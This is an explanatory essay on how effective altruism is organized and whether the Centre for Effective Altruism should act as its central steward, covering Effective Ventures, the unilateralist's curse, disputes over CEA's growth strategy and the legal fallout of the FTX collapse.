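# Whether Effective Altruism Should Have a Central Stewarding Organization

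## How effective altruism is organized and what its central organization does

Effective altruism (EA) is both the project of using evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good and the movement of people and organizations who act on what they find. It took shape around 2011. Some followers give a fixed share of their income to charities that evaluators rate highly, and others choose careers based on how much good they expect to do. Their main causes are global health, the welfare of farmed animals and, increasingly, the dangers of advanced AI. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, the philosopher Peter Singer (2026) puts the movement's size at tens of thousands of people worldwide.

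No organization is in charge of effective altruism. The movement has no leader and no official spokesperson, as eNCA's news agency report *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) noted. But one nonprofit, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), runs the largest conferences, the main discussion forum, a set of grant-making funds and a team that takes complaints. People have long argued about whether one organization should do so much, and the debate also involves a few other organizations.

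Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder of efforts to build the movement. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion, for causes including malaria vaccines, housing reform and AI safety.

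Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was for a time the best-known effective altruist. FTX's charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, ran a grant program called the Future Fund. By August 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism* entry, CEA had received nearly $14 million from the Future Fund, about two-fifths of what it had received from Open Philanthropy. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

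### From a legal umbrella to Effective Ventures

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) began as a legal entity for two young Oxford organizations to share: Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. In 2011 their directors wanted to hire paid staff, and for that they needed a registered charity. Its working title was "High Impact Alliance". William MacAskill, a philosopher who managed Giving What We Can at the time, went back through the old emails for *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* (2014). He found that seventeen people voted on the name on 5 December 2011, and that "Centre for Effective Altruism" clearly beat the other options, which included "Rational Altruist Community" and "Big Visions Network". Nobody expected the public to hear of the Centre, since it was meant to be only a legal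 entity. The founders incorporated the company in February 2012, and the charity regulator for England and Wales registered it that November.

People working under the umbrella charity then started conferences, support for local groups, an online forum and a community health team, and these projects together were also called CEA. So "CEA" could mean the charity that housed 80,000 Hours or a separate team within that charity. Jeff Kaufman, a longtime member of the movement, explained the difference in *CEA Disambiguation* (2022). In September 2022 the umbrella charity renamed itself Effective Ventures (EV), and the community-building project kept the old name. EV mentioned the change only in passing, in an announcement about something else, and many people missed it.

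Effective Ventures (EV) was a linked pair of charities, one British and one American, that acted as fiscal sponsor to the projects under them. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that legally houses other projects and handles their money, staff contracts and compliance. The projects were not legal entities, so EV employed their staff. Each project had its own head, who set its strategy, but EV's trustees were legally responsible for all of the projects and could replace their heads.

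Readers of Kaufman's post disagreed about whether EV's projects were separate organizations. One argued that a single board meant a single organization, so any complaint about CEA was a complaint about EV. Others replied that project heads had the freedom of chief executives rather than department managers, and that it made little sense to blame CEA's staff for another project's purchase. Legally the projects were one organization, as the critic said, but in daily practice they had the independence the defenders described. This mismatch is a large part of why outsiders found the arrangement so hard to understand.

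EV's trustees have since been moving the projects into separate legal entities, and CEA was the last to remain in EV. EV UK (2025) expects to wind down in 2026 or later.

### What CEA does now

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is CEA?* page sets out six lines of work:

- **Conferences.** CEA runs EA Global and supports the regional EAGx events and smaller summits that local organizers put on.
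- **Local groups.** It supports hundreds of student and city groups, with extra help for those at a few leading universities.
- **Community support.** Members can bring problems they have seen or experienced to its community health team.
- **Online resources.** It builds and moderates the EA Forum, and produces effectivealtruism.org and a newsletter.
- **Communications.** Its staff deal with the press and advise others who speak publicly about EA.
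- **Grants.** Through EA Funds, which merged into CEA in July 2025, it pools donations and passes them on to projects in several causes.

CEA grew from 42 core staff at the end of 2024 to 66 at the end of 2025. It spent $21.8 million on operations in 2025, excluding the grants EA Funds made. These figures come from the annual review by its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, and his chief of staff (Zach and Oscar, 2026). Thirteen of the new staff transferred from EV's operations team or from EA Funds.

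The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) also needs staff to operate independently. Its *Meet the team* page listed 63 staff in late November 2026. Twenty worked in operations, which includes finance, law and recruitment, and five worked in community health. According to the same website, CEA has a three-member board and its own legal entities in the United States and Britain.

### How the movement makes decisions

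MacAskill's post *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA* (June 2023) gives the fullest account of who decides what. He had sat on the board of EV's British charity for eleven years, so he knew how the system looked to insiders, but he says it often looked quite different to everyone else.

Effective altruism has no chief executive or leadership team. Its funding is the closest thing it has to a center. MacAskill estimated that Open Philanthropy supplied roughly 70 percent of the funding for movement-building, excluding the Future Fund's grants. A movement-building project with a budget of $1 million a year or more probably needed Open Philanthropy's support. The senior people also knew one another. MacAskill named seventeen, including himself, all of whom had worked at Open Philanthropy or held a senior post at EV. In most years CEA brings together about thirty such people at the Coordination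 Forum (formerly the "Leaders' Forum"), an invitation-only meeting where the participants largely set the program themselves.

Most coordination is less formal than that. Someone planning a major project asks a range of people for criticism and revises the plan, or someone with an idea but no time looks for a person to take it on. Effective altruists tend to disapprove of going ahead with a project that most others think harmful. Ideally, MacAskill wrote, each person consulted would estimate the plan's expected value, meaning its good and bad outcomes weighted by their probability, and the project would go ahead only if the median estimate was positive. If five people estimated a plan's value at +10, +2, −1, −3 and −6, the median would be −1 and the plan should stop, even though the most enthusiastic of the five would have carried it out alone. MacAskill thought it debatable how far people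 follow this rule in practice.

He calls the whole arrangement a "do-ocracy", in which whoever takes on a task decides how to do it, provided they take account of the effects on everyone else. Emma Abele and James Aung thought CEA was serving some student groups poorly, so they started the Global Challenges Project to serve those groups themselves. The founders of Probably Good, a careers service, had similar concerns about 80,000 Hours. Neither project needed permission from the existing organization, but both received money from Open Philanthropy, so their freedom to compete depended partly on the same funder.

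Blame is hard to assign in a do-ocracy. In a company, the chief executive is responsible for a failure if nobody else is. MacAskill wrote that in EA, often no one was formally responsible for a problem or for making sure that somebody was. Calls for "EA" to do something produce no action unless they name a person or a project. When something useful does not exist, it is usually because nobody tried to build it, though members tend to assume that better-informed people considered it and decided against it.

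MacAskill also described a quarrel that he said came up all the time. Someone helps with a shared problem and does a passable job, but onlookers criticize the result as if the helper had taken responsibility for the whole problem. The helper, who promised nothing, resents this. MacAskill mostly sympathized with the helper, but he allowed that the onlookers have a point if the helper keeps out others who would have done the work. In that case, the helper takes on something close to a formal duty. An organization the size of CEA, with "Effective Altruism" in its name, can easily keep others out without intending to.

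In 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) said it did not think of itself as "having or wanting control over the EA community", in a statement that MacAskill quoted. The strategy Zach and Oscar describe for 2025 and 2026 rests on "stewardship", which they define as taking more responsibility for EA living up to its potential. CEA plans to play a leading part in setting common goals, coordinating, and providing public goods (things like a shared reputation, which benefit everyone whether or not they pay). This role still falls some way short of control, but it goes well beyond what CEA was willing to claim two years earlier.

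### Five dimensions of centralization

People who argue about EA often mean different things by "centralized." MacAskill split centralization into five dimensions and assessed where the movement falls on each.

| Dimension | What it measures | EA in 2023, according to MacAskill |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making power | How far a few people determine what the whole group does, whether they control its money, and who answers for the results | In the middle |
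| Ownership | Whether anyone legally owns the things that make up the group, such as its brand | Very decentralized |
| Group membership | How hard it is to get in or out, and how sharply the group draws its boundary | Fairly decentralized |
| Information flow | Whether information only travels down from decision-makers, or also up to them and sideways | Fairly decentralized |
| Culture | Whether people feel free to act on their own judgment or feel they ought to defer | In the middle |

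MacAskill reported that nobody held a trademark on "effective altruism", and anyone could call themselves an effective altruist. Conference organizers can turn a person away, moderators can ban them from the Forum and funders can decline to pay them, but nobody can expel them from the movement.

Decision-making power is harder to assess, and MacAskill divided it too, by the reasons one person does what another wants. The first person may be responding to authority, where refusal would bring a penalty such as lost pay; to deference, where they trust the other's judgment without knowing the reasons; or to persuasion, where the reasons convince them. He rarely saw anyone in EA give orders without giving reasons. Deference was common, and people often chose a field because others they thought better informed had called it important. In his view, effective altruists prize independent thought and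 contrarian opinions, but many are so scrupulous that they fear being a "bad EA" if they step out of line.

Overall, he thought the movement was about as centralized as Protestantism or Buddhism, far less centralized than a company but more so than the scientific community. He called this "the worst of both worlds", because outsiders saw EA as a single entity while its members got few of the benefits of tight coordination.

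These placements are one insider's judgment, and the two in the middle are open to challenge. Someone who gave more weight to the funder with 70 percent of the money, and to the legal host that then housed most movement-building work, could fairly rate decision-making power as more concentrated than MacAskill did. Since 2023, the movement has become less centralized in one respect, because nearly all projects have left the shared legal host, and more centralized in another, because CEA has grown, absorbed EA Funds and claimed a larger role.

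### Why the collapse of FTX started a dispute

Before November 2022, few people outside the core organizations had reason to care how the movement was organized. Two of the British charity's trustees then turned out to have ties to FTX. One was chief executive of the FTX Foundation and the other was an unpaid adviser to the Future Fund, according to the Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024), which found no evidence that conflicts of interest over FTX's money had gone unmanaged. Members who had thought of CEA, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can as separate bodies learned that one board could influence all of them. *Bad Omens in current EA Governance* (2022), a Forum post from that December, called this "very strange to learn". Those who asked also learned that nobody had been responsible for watching over the movement as a whole.

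The answers proposed since then fall into four broad camps. CEA's present leaders want one strong steward. They think how the movement develops depends on how CEA develops, so investing in CEA is part of the steward's job.

Others would keep the services but have separate organizations provide them. MacAskill, who leaned toward decentralization without much confidence, raised the possibility of dissolving CEA into its component projects. He was most enthusiastic about new organizations that would offer something useful to the whole movement without trying to control it, and he saw good reasons to keep them separate.

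A third camp wants an elected body, so that those who act for the movement are accountable to its members. That requires a membership list, which EA has never had. MacAskill considered a membership system like that of the Scouts or the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, and judged it extremely hard to bring about. An elected steward would have to tighten group membership, one of the dimensions on which EA is loosest, before it could address decision-making power.

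The remaining position is that the movement needs no steward. On this view, EA should resemble an academic field, which nobody runs and where people start a journal or conference when they notice one is missing. MacAskill also found that comparison attractive. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, said in a story carried by eNCA that the lack of a leader is a good thing, even if it means that "sometimes the story doesn't get told."

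## What a central steward is for, and what competition does better

The case for a steward begins with work that would help every organization in the movement but that none has enough reason to pay for alone. Suppose a year of good press work would cost $1 million and be worth $100,000 to each of twenty organizations. The work is worth doing because together they would gain $2 million, but an organization that paid for it alone would lose $900,000, so each does better by waiting for the others. CEA's *Building sustainable momentum* similarly describes the EA name as something people benefit from without contributing to it. Fundraising has the same problem. Robinson and Howie (2025) observed in *Stewardship* that nobody was responsible for finding new donors for the movement as a whole. Many organizations, including CEA, had never learned to raise money because they could always go to Open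 Philanthropy or FTX.

One organization's mistakes can also harm the others. In *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, MacAskill gives three examples: associating with a very public new donor, releasing information that could make a man-made pandemic easier to cause, and handling people who behave badly. The organization that makes such a decision bears only part of any harm. Outsiders often treat EA as one entity however it is organized, so being a separate charity gives the others little protection.

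A central organization can also reduce duplicated work. A large organization only has to work out once how to set up a legal entity, keep accounts and run a human resources department. Separate founders may also build the same thing twice while other needs go unmet. In a market, producers can see from rising prices what people want more of, but charities have no equivalent signal, so it helps if someone looks over the whole movement and notices what is missing.

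As a movement grows, its ideals also tend to drift toward those of the society around it. MacAskill thought a central body could slow this drift. Without coordination, EA may also grow faster or slower than is best, and no single student group or charity can adjust the movement's growth rate.

His last major argument is that a centralized movement can decentralize more easily than a scattered one can centralize, so a movement that doesn't know which it should be has a reason to keep its options open by staying centralized for now. EA's history supports this only in part, because individual services have moved in both directions. Giving What We Can was separate, merged with CEA and then separated again, and EA Funds left CEA and came back. The argument works better for the general acceptance that a particular body may act for everyone, which would be hard to rebuild once lost.

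These arguments show that somebody should do the work, but not that a single organization should do all of it. A government can tax people to pay for public goods, while a steward has to persuade donors, who can just as well pay one organization for press work and another for fundraising. MacAskill also points out that some centralization is almost inevitable, because a few people hold most of the wealth and a few attract most of the attention. These donors and public figures will have outsized influence whether or not anyone plans it.

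### The unilateralist's curse

Harms that fall on everyone become more likely as more people gain the power to cause them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this happens even when everybody means well. In 1859, for example, an Australian grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits, partly to have something to hunt. Many other people could have done so and hadn't, but it took only one person who thought a few rabbits could do little harm. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

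In their model, *N* people each estimate a project's value with some random error, and go ahead if their estimate is above zero. If the project is harmful, each person has some probability *p* of making an error large enough to make it look good. The probability that at least one person goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches 1 as *N* grows, even though nobody is biased or selfish. The most optimistic person decides for the group, much as the most optimistic bidder at an auction wins and overpays.

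Suppose ten groups could each launch a project that would damage the whole movement, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. The probability that all ten judge it correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one launches it. If the project needed votes from six of the ten groups, it would pass about once in 6,800 cases.

Bostrom and colleagues consider several remedies. People can pool their information. They can also lower their own estimates, as experienced bidders do, by asking what the project is probably worth *given* that nobody else wants to do it. In one version of the model, where projects vary in value about as much as people's errors do, each person in a group of two should act only if their estimate is above 0.54 standard deviations. In a group of four, the threshold is 1. People can also let someone else decide.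 Even an arbitrary rule, such as allowing only the tallest person to act, would lift the curse, because the decision would be exposed to only one person's errors.

A steward with the last word on risky projects would have the same role as the tallest person. In the ten-group example it would cut the risk from 65% to 10%, even if its judgment were no better than anyone else's. But a vote would cut the risk much further, and people can arrange one without a permanent center. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety. They held off until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975. So the curse is a good reason to consult others before acting, and a steward is one of several ways to organize the consultation.

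The majority's low error rate depends on the ten groups making their mistakes independently. Suppose that half of each group's 10% risk of error comes from a shared source, such as a flawed report they have all read, so that all ten are wrong together 5% of the time. The chance that someone launches the harmful project falls to 45%, but the majority now approves it 5% of the time, more than 300 times as often as before. Effective altruists read the same forum, often defer to the same senior people and mostly depend on the same funder, so ten of their votes contain less information than ten votes from strangers. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, advised people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally" and imagined a religion whose followers take all their opinions from one guru. The followers could outvote everyone else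 while contributing a single judgment.

The result also changes if the project is good but its merits are hard to see. The last column of the table shows how often such a project goes ahead if each group has only a 20% chance of recognizing its merits.

| Who decides | Harmful project, independent errors | Harmful project, half of each group's error risk shared | Good project that few appreciate |
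|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the ten groups | 65% | 45% | 89% |
| One gatekeeper | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| A majority of the ten | 0.015% | 5% | 0.6% |

The gatekeeper prevents most of the harm but also most of the good. If harmful and good projects are equally common and errors are independent, letting everyone act is better than having a gatekeeper unless a harmful project does more than about one and a quarter times as much harm as a good one does good. Most failed projects are well below that threshold because they waste only some money and a few people's time, but a project that disgraces the movement or helps somebody build a weapon far exceeds it.

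Adding gatekeepers who can each veto a project makes good projects more likely to be blocked. Bostrom and colleagues show that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse when any one party can block a decision, as each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can. If ten groups each held a veto, and each independently had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting, they would block a good project 65% of the time.

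History gives critics of the curse some support. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have opposed. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most people with access to them would probably have voted against it. But Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that people already have plenty of reasons to conform, from loyalty to fear of losing their funding, and that in most fields a general rule against acting alone would only slow things down.

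Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics of the curse and asks where it matters. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials can catch the problem. Most entrepreneurs who ignore majority opinion fail, but society gains from the few who succeed. He thinks the curse is serious for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where no such safeguards exist.

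By that test, research that could help someone start a pandemic needs wide agreement, but anyone can start a second careers service without permission, because users can ignore it if it is bad. Another LessWrong commenter thought the curse fits EA better than it fits society as a whole, because effective altruists mostly share the same aims, as the model assumes. That seems right. It strengthens the case for consultation on a few dangerous decisions, but has little bearing on who should run the conferences.

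### What competition does better

Effective altruists include student activists, academics, people working in national security and very rich philanthropists. MacAskill doubted that one organization could speak to all of them. The best way to explain EA also varies by country and cause, and the people working in each usually know more about it than a central organization does.

Competition lets people choose the better service, and it gives each provider a reason to improve. MacAskill's favorite comparison is to his own field, analytic philosophy. As he recalls it, the American Philosophical Association used to advertise jobs. Then two philosophers, David Bourget and David Chalmers, built a better site called PhilJobs, and the Association now uses theirs. Two other philosophers founded an online journal, *Philosophers' Imprint*, because they thought they could run one better than the existing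 publishers. The field got these better services without anyone having to reform the Association or take it over. The Association still holds the field's three largest conferences, but MacAskill says philosophers rarely think about it.

He offers this as a guide to how much centralization is reasonable, without claiming that EA should copy it. But the comparison makes decentralization look easier than it would be in EA. Hundreds of universities pay philosophers' salaries, and they don't mind which job site philosophers use. In EA, would-be rivals mostly depend on the same funder as CEA, so there is only as much competition as that funder wants.

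A center can also preserve its founders' mistakes. If the first influential thinkers were wrong about something important, and their views have become the default, people who disagree are more likely to leave, and those who stay will agree even more. MacAskill ranked this risk among the strongest reasons to decentralize. Losing dissenters also weakens the center's own safeguards, because the remaining members are more likely to make the same errors, which a majority vote cannot catch.

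A recognized center also makes people more likely to assume that someone better informed is handling a problem, so nobody may ever provide a service that CEA neglects for bad reasons. A movement without a center has gaps too, but people who notice them have less reason to leave them to someone else.

The last difficulty is enforcement. CEA cannot expel anyone from EA, and its penalties, such as a ban from the Forum, would be a harsh response to disagreement with a strategic plan. This makes a steward a weaker remedy for the curse. If three of the ten groups in the earlier example ignored the gatekeeper, the chance of the harmful project going ahead would rise from 10% to 34%.

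MacAskill leaned toward decentralization because of the danger of fixed ideas, the benefits of competition and, "above all", his belief that further centralization probably couldn't be made to work. He thought the best arguments for centralization were keeping options open and dealing with bad actors. He saw losses either way, since a centralized movement has fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. He thought the centralization of EA after about 2015 had been right at the time.

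He therefore gave the most weight to a practical problem, which was that nobody obvious had the ability, desire and legitimacy to lead a more centralized movement. CEA was looking for a new head at the time, and he wrote that if that person wanted to lead in this way and could win people's trust, he would be interested to see them experiment with more centralization in some areas.

### Stewardship without ownership

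Zachary Robinson became CEA's chief executive in early 2024, and he wanted the job. The board had been open to other directions. Robinson and Howie say they decided against winding CEA down, breaking it up, renaming it, or turning it into an AI organization. Their March 2025 strategy commits CEA to a "principles-first" approach, which means promoting EA's general way of thinking ahead of any particular cause.

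CEA chose the word "stewardship" to contrast with ownership. An owner would have sole responsibility for the movement and could make decisions that everyone else had to follow, and CEA disclaims both. It says it wants other leaders alongside it, will put resources into helping them, and will celebrate other people's forums and events if they are good, even where they compete with its own. But CEA will no longer assume that somebody else will act. If the movement needs something, CEA's staff should feel a "heroic responsibility" to see that it happens, whether they do it themselves or help others do it.

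That directly addresses the problem of gaps, because somebody now has the job of noticing them, but it is a weaker answer to the case for competition. Robinson and Howie also write that CEA will step in where it thinks it can do better than "someone who is already there", even if that causes some friction. An organization of CEA's size can crowd out a small rival just by announcing plans in the same area, without having any authority over it.

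The argument that CEA should expand because the movement's path depends on it is also circular. Each round of investment makes the movement depend more on CEA, which would justify the next round. Nothing in the argument indicates when CEA would be big enough.

They have a better case that CEA should do the job now. CEA already runs the events and the Forum, and few others had volunteered. Robinson had also tried to build the trust that MacAskill thought a leader would need, by visiting more than half a dozen countries and holding over 200 one-on-one meetings in 2024.

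Growth was to be the "cornerstone" of the plan. Robinson and Howie, who called it "Community Building 101", argued that more people using EA's principles would do more good, and that a growing movement would show funders and the public that EA had recovered from FTX. They ruled out growing regardless of the downsides, but within days two readers questioned the emphasis on growth. Neel Nanda thought that better governance and a fuller account of what had gone wrong over FTX would do more for morale than new recruits. Chris Leong thought the emphasis conflicted with putting principles first, because few people truly share the principles and a movement teaches them better when it grows slowly. Jessica McCurdy, who leads CEA's work on growth, replied that very few people have heard of EA, so many who would share its principles have never had the chance. She said the aim was moderate growth over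 several years. Nanda was largely satisfied, and said that CEA's phrase "sustainable momentum" expressed the idea much better than "growth" did.

The first year's numbers were good. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) divides the people who use CEA's programs into tiers, from those exploring EA to those already having an impact. CEA had aimed to grow by 7.5 to 10 percent in 2025, and every tier grew by 20 to 25 percent while like-for-like spending barely rose. EA Global attendance rose by 28 percent without a lower bar for admission.

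The "exploring" tier rose from 47,000 people to 58,000, and by far the largest group in it was visitors who viewed at least three pages of effectivealtruism.org. The number of people logging in to the Forum rose by 1 percent. The highest tier that CEA measured grew from about 2,250 people to 2,700. It counts people who had used a CEA program in the previous three years and now held a job that CEA considered high-impact, based on their LinkedIn profiles. Li and colleagues do not claim that CEA's programs caused all these career changes. The figures show that CEA can reach more people, but they don't measure how well those people reason about how to do good, which became the subject of the next dispute.

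### A steward who recruits

In May 2026 a former CEA employee who writes as hbesceli published *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*. The author had worked on CEA's support for local groups from 2016 to 2021, and had returned in 2025 for about a year to manage grants at the EA Infrastructure Fund. The author wants EA to have a steward and agrees that it should put principles first, but thinks CEA is steering in the wrong direction.

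Effective altruists like to say that EA is a question, "How can I do the most good?", rather than an ideology. But hbesceli thinks EA is becoming an ideology and in that sense is dying, regardless of attendance. People who have lived by EA's principles for years now call themselves "EA-adjacent". Few of the ones hbesceli knows post on the Forum, and none belongs to a local group.

The post partly blames a model borrowed from technology startups. CEA and 80,000 Hours both went through Y Combinator, a well-known startup program, and EA's community builders think in terms of a funnel that moves people from first contact to a high-impact job. Because nobody can count "the most good" the way a startup counts revenue, community builders count career changes instead. Goodhart's law then applies, meaning that a measure stops being a good one when people try to increase it.

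The post's best evidence comes from hbesceli's own work running the program through which CEA paid local organizers between 2018 and 2021. The program judged organizers mainly by examples of members who had gone on to jobs that might have a large impact. Those organizers often gave one-on-one career advice, and an organizer whose next grant may depend on which job a member chooses is badly placed to help that member consider the choice openly. Students would be right to distrust a guidance counselor who was paid to fill particular jobs for the same reason. Looking back, hbesceli regards judging organizers this way as a mistake, but admits that its effects are hard to know.

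Recruitment also selects for people who already share EA's usual conclusions, or its taste for numbers and economic reasoning, because they are easiest to engage. Others may hold the principles just as sincerely but seem less "aligned", get fewer opportunities and leave. The recruitment funnel has little to offer people who reach its end, so the movement loses contact with the members who could best pass on its habits of thought.

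According to hbesceli, CEA has mistaken the loss of trust after FTX for an image problem. EA's leaders had supported and celebrated Bankman-Fried, so people had some reason to trust them less afterward. Better communications cannot fix that, and a strategy of "honest and positive messaging" leaves open what CEA will do when the honest message is negative. The steward hbesceli wants would start by asking whether EA really embodies its principles, try to build something that experienced members want to belong to, and inform newcomers rather than persuade them. The post credits CEA for its criticism contest and for admitting people to EA Global on the basis of principles, but treats these as partial fixes to a system that otherwise works against these aims.

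If hbesceli is right, the argument from dilution is much weaker. It assumed that a center would protect the movement's ideals while others pursued growth, but a center with annual growth targets has its own reasons to pursue growth. Breaking up the center wouldn't solve this by itself, because the local organizers in hbesceli's example were already spread across many cities and still shared the same incentive, which came from how their funder measured success.

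McCurdy replied for CEA on 8 June. She agreed that it matters for EA to remain a question, but wrote that "a question that never gets acted on doesn't help anyone." She said CEA keeps metrics partly to check that people do act, and knows that every metric can mislead. She asked for data or other evidence of where CEA's work was harming the community's health. The request is fair but hard to meet, because CEA counts participants far more thoroughly than anyone measures the quality of the movement's thinking.

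Others disputed the diagnosis. Arden Koehler, a longtime effective altruist, said that people like her still give, work on important problems and argue with one another about how to do good, though less often on the Forum. She accepted that open exploration has declined, and attributed this partly to a sense that advanced AI is coming soon and leaves less time for debate. Tristan Katz compared community builders to science teachers, who explain what their field has found and still encourage students to question it. When Euan McLean asked whether EA's answers deserve as much confidence as cell biology, Katz fell back on a comparison with economics. The philosopher Richard Chappell pointed out that if EA is working well, failing to grow would leave a great deal of good undone.

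The little survey data cited in the debate doesn't clearly support either side. James Herbert cited the 2024 EA Survey, in which overall satisfaction with the community was stable. People who joined longer ago were less satisfied, as hbesceli would predict, but they were about as likely as newer members to expect to stay. The survey was also too early to show any effect of the growth strategy.

Sarah Cheng, who had been responsible for hitting the targets, gave hbesceli stronger support in July. She ran the CEA team behind the Forum and the newsletter until she left for 80,000 Hours. In *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026), she wrote that she was proud her team had met all its growth goals for 2025, but that the work had come closer to chasing the metric for its own sake than she was comfortable with. On the Forum, drama attracted the most engagement and produced the worst discussions. She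 wanted stricter moderation of new posts, although fewer people would post in the short term, and said she would be happier with a smaller and healthier Forum.

Cheng thought growth made sense as a goal if the part of EA that works out how to do the most good is healthy, but she was not convinced that it is. Her team had already stopped pursuing growth in 2026 for everything except its job board. Based on conversations inside CEA, she expected the strategy for 2027 onward to start to cover that neglected half of the project.

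## How one failure spreads through shared entities, money and people

Charities that do unrelated work can still bring one another down if they belong to the same legal entity, depend on the same donor, or rely on the same few people to govern them. The projects inside Effective Ventures (EV) had all three ties when FTX collapsed, and most of the repair work since then has addressed the shared legal entity.

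### How a fiscal sponsor works

Someone who starts a charity normally has to register it, recruit a board, set up payroll and file accounts, sometimes in more than one country. A project inside a fiscal sponsor such as EV can skip most of this because the sponsor's staff do it.

By November 2022 EV housed eleven projects and three independent researchers, according to Zachary Robinson's *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024). Besides those already mentioned, the projects included a magazine, a fellowship for teenagers and Wytham Abbey, an events venue near Oxford. Robinson began running EV's American charity in January 2023 and took over CEA a year later.

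The drawback of the arrangement is that the sponsor is liable for every project's debts. If a conference team signs a venue contract and can't pay, the venue's owner has a claim against the sponsor, whose money includes whatever a careers service under the same sponsor has raised. The careers service could then lose its budget because of the conference team's contract.

Donors can limit this danger by restricting their gifts to a particular purpose. A commenter on Robinson's post pointed out that in some jurisdictions these restrictions protect the money even from the charity's creditors, if the charity manages its finances correctly. But a project whose money is safe still has a serious problem if the entity that employs its staff becomes insolvent.

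EV's bookkeeping was unreliable. In 2022 some of its projects spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, so in effect they were using EV's unrestricted funds, which EV had not committed to them. Robinson calls this "a clear mistake". EV also had no policy for what would happen if one project ran out of money or took risks that endangered the others.

EV's British charity also had little money of its own to absorb a shock. Its free reserves, meaning unrestricted money that the trustees had not set aside for a purpose or tied up in fixed assets, were £1.3 million in deficit in June 2024. A year later they stood at £62,563, although the charity's total funds were £17.8 million, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2025). In the same accounts, almost a quarter of the year's recorded spending was an £8.6 million write-down on one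 project's building, Wytham Abbey, which the charity bought in 2022 and sold for £6 million in November 2025.

### What the FTX collapse did to EV

When a company goes bankrupt, the managers of its remaining assets (the bankruptcy estate) can try to recover money it gave away before it failed, to pay its creditors. EV had received FTX money, so it faced a possible claim as soon as FTX filed for bankruptcy. It had also been counting on millions more over the following years.

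On 19 November 2022 the trustees of EV's British charity reported a serious incident to the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. They set aside the £3.3 million and $300,000 that the charity then held from FTX and its affiliates. They also obtained from the National Crime Agency a defense against money laundering, which protects people who must handle money they suspect came from crime.

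Nick Beckstead and William MacAskill, the two trustees with ties to FTX, could not help with any of this because they had withdrawn from every discussion about FTX. Both later resigned. Their absence was harder to manage because EV had no chief executive in Britain or America, so its unpaid trustees had to make the executive decisions too. They appointed Howie Lempel to run the British charity that November and Robinson to run the American one in January. Even then, each board met for an hour twice a week for many months. A separate complaint about a trustee's past conduct led to a second incident report in February 2023. By October 2024, everyone who had sat on either board at the time of the collapse had left.

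The Charity Commission opened a formal inquiry on 19 December 2022 and published its findings seventeen months later. It concluded that the trustees had acted diligently and quickly to protect the charity's assets. Its criticisms concerned the years before the collapse:

- With two trustees holding positions at FTX's charities, it was unclear at any given time whom they were acting for.
- Nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognize a conflict of interest.
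- New trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022, a month before FTX failed.
- As income grew, staff did not follow the charity's financial policies or review them regularly, and there was no dedicated finance team until 2022.

According to Robinson, the projects' combined budgets exceeded $100 million, but in mid-2022 EV had only one in-house lawyer, who had started that July and covered the British operations. The American charity had no full-time in-house lawyer.

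EV also hired the law firm Mintz to find out what its people had known. Mintz's lawyers held dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and found no evidence that anyone at EV knew about the fraud. The investigation and related work cost more than $750,000 in legal fees and also took up EV staff time. EV has not published the details.

In December 2023 EV announced that its two charities had settled with the FTX estate for $26,786,503. That was the full amount they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to EV's *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. The British charity paid $4,246,503. The American charity's share was therefore about $22.5 million, which matches the court filing that the Forum user Habryka had pointed out.

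No project had to contribute from its own budget. All of the settlement money came either from FTX originally or from a donor who agreed to this use. The announcement did not name the donor, but Habryka guessed that it was Open Philanthropy. If he was right, the projects' dependence on one funder, usually a weakness, helped save them here, because a wealthy donor with a stake in every project has a strong reason to rescue the entity that houses them.

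### One legal risk, one rule for everybody

EV's lawyers strongly advised it against making public statements. In November and December 2022, staff and board members needed central approval to comment publicly on FTX. EV loosened the rule in late December and again in February 2023, after which only comments on EV's legal structure or its relationship with FTX needed approval.

Because the projects shared a legal entity, EV's rule on public statements about FTX was stricter than some of them would have chosen. CEA had good reasons to speak, because its members wanted an explanation, while other EV projects gained nothing from doing so. But a careless remark might have provoked a lawsuit that affected all of them, so EV set its policy with the most exposed projects in mind.

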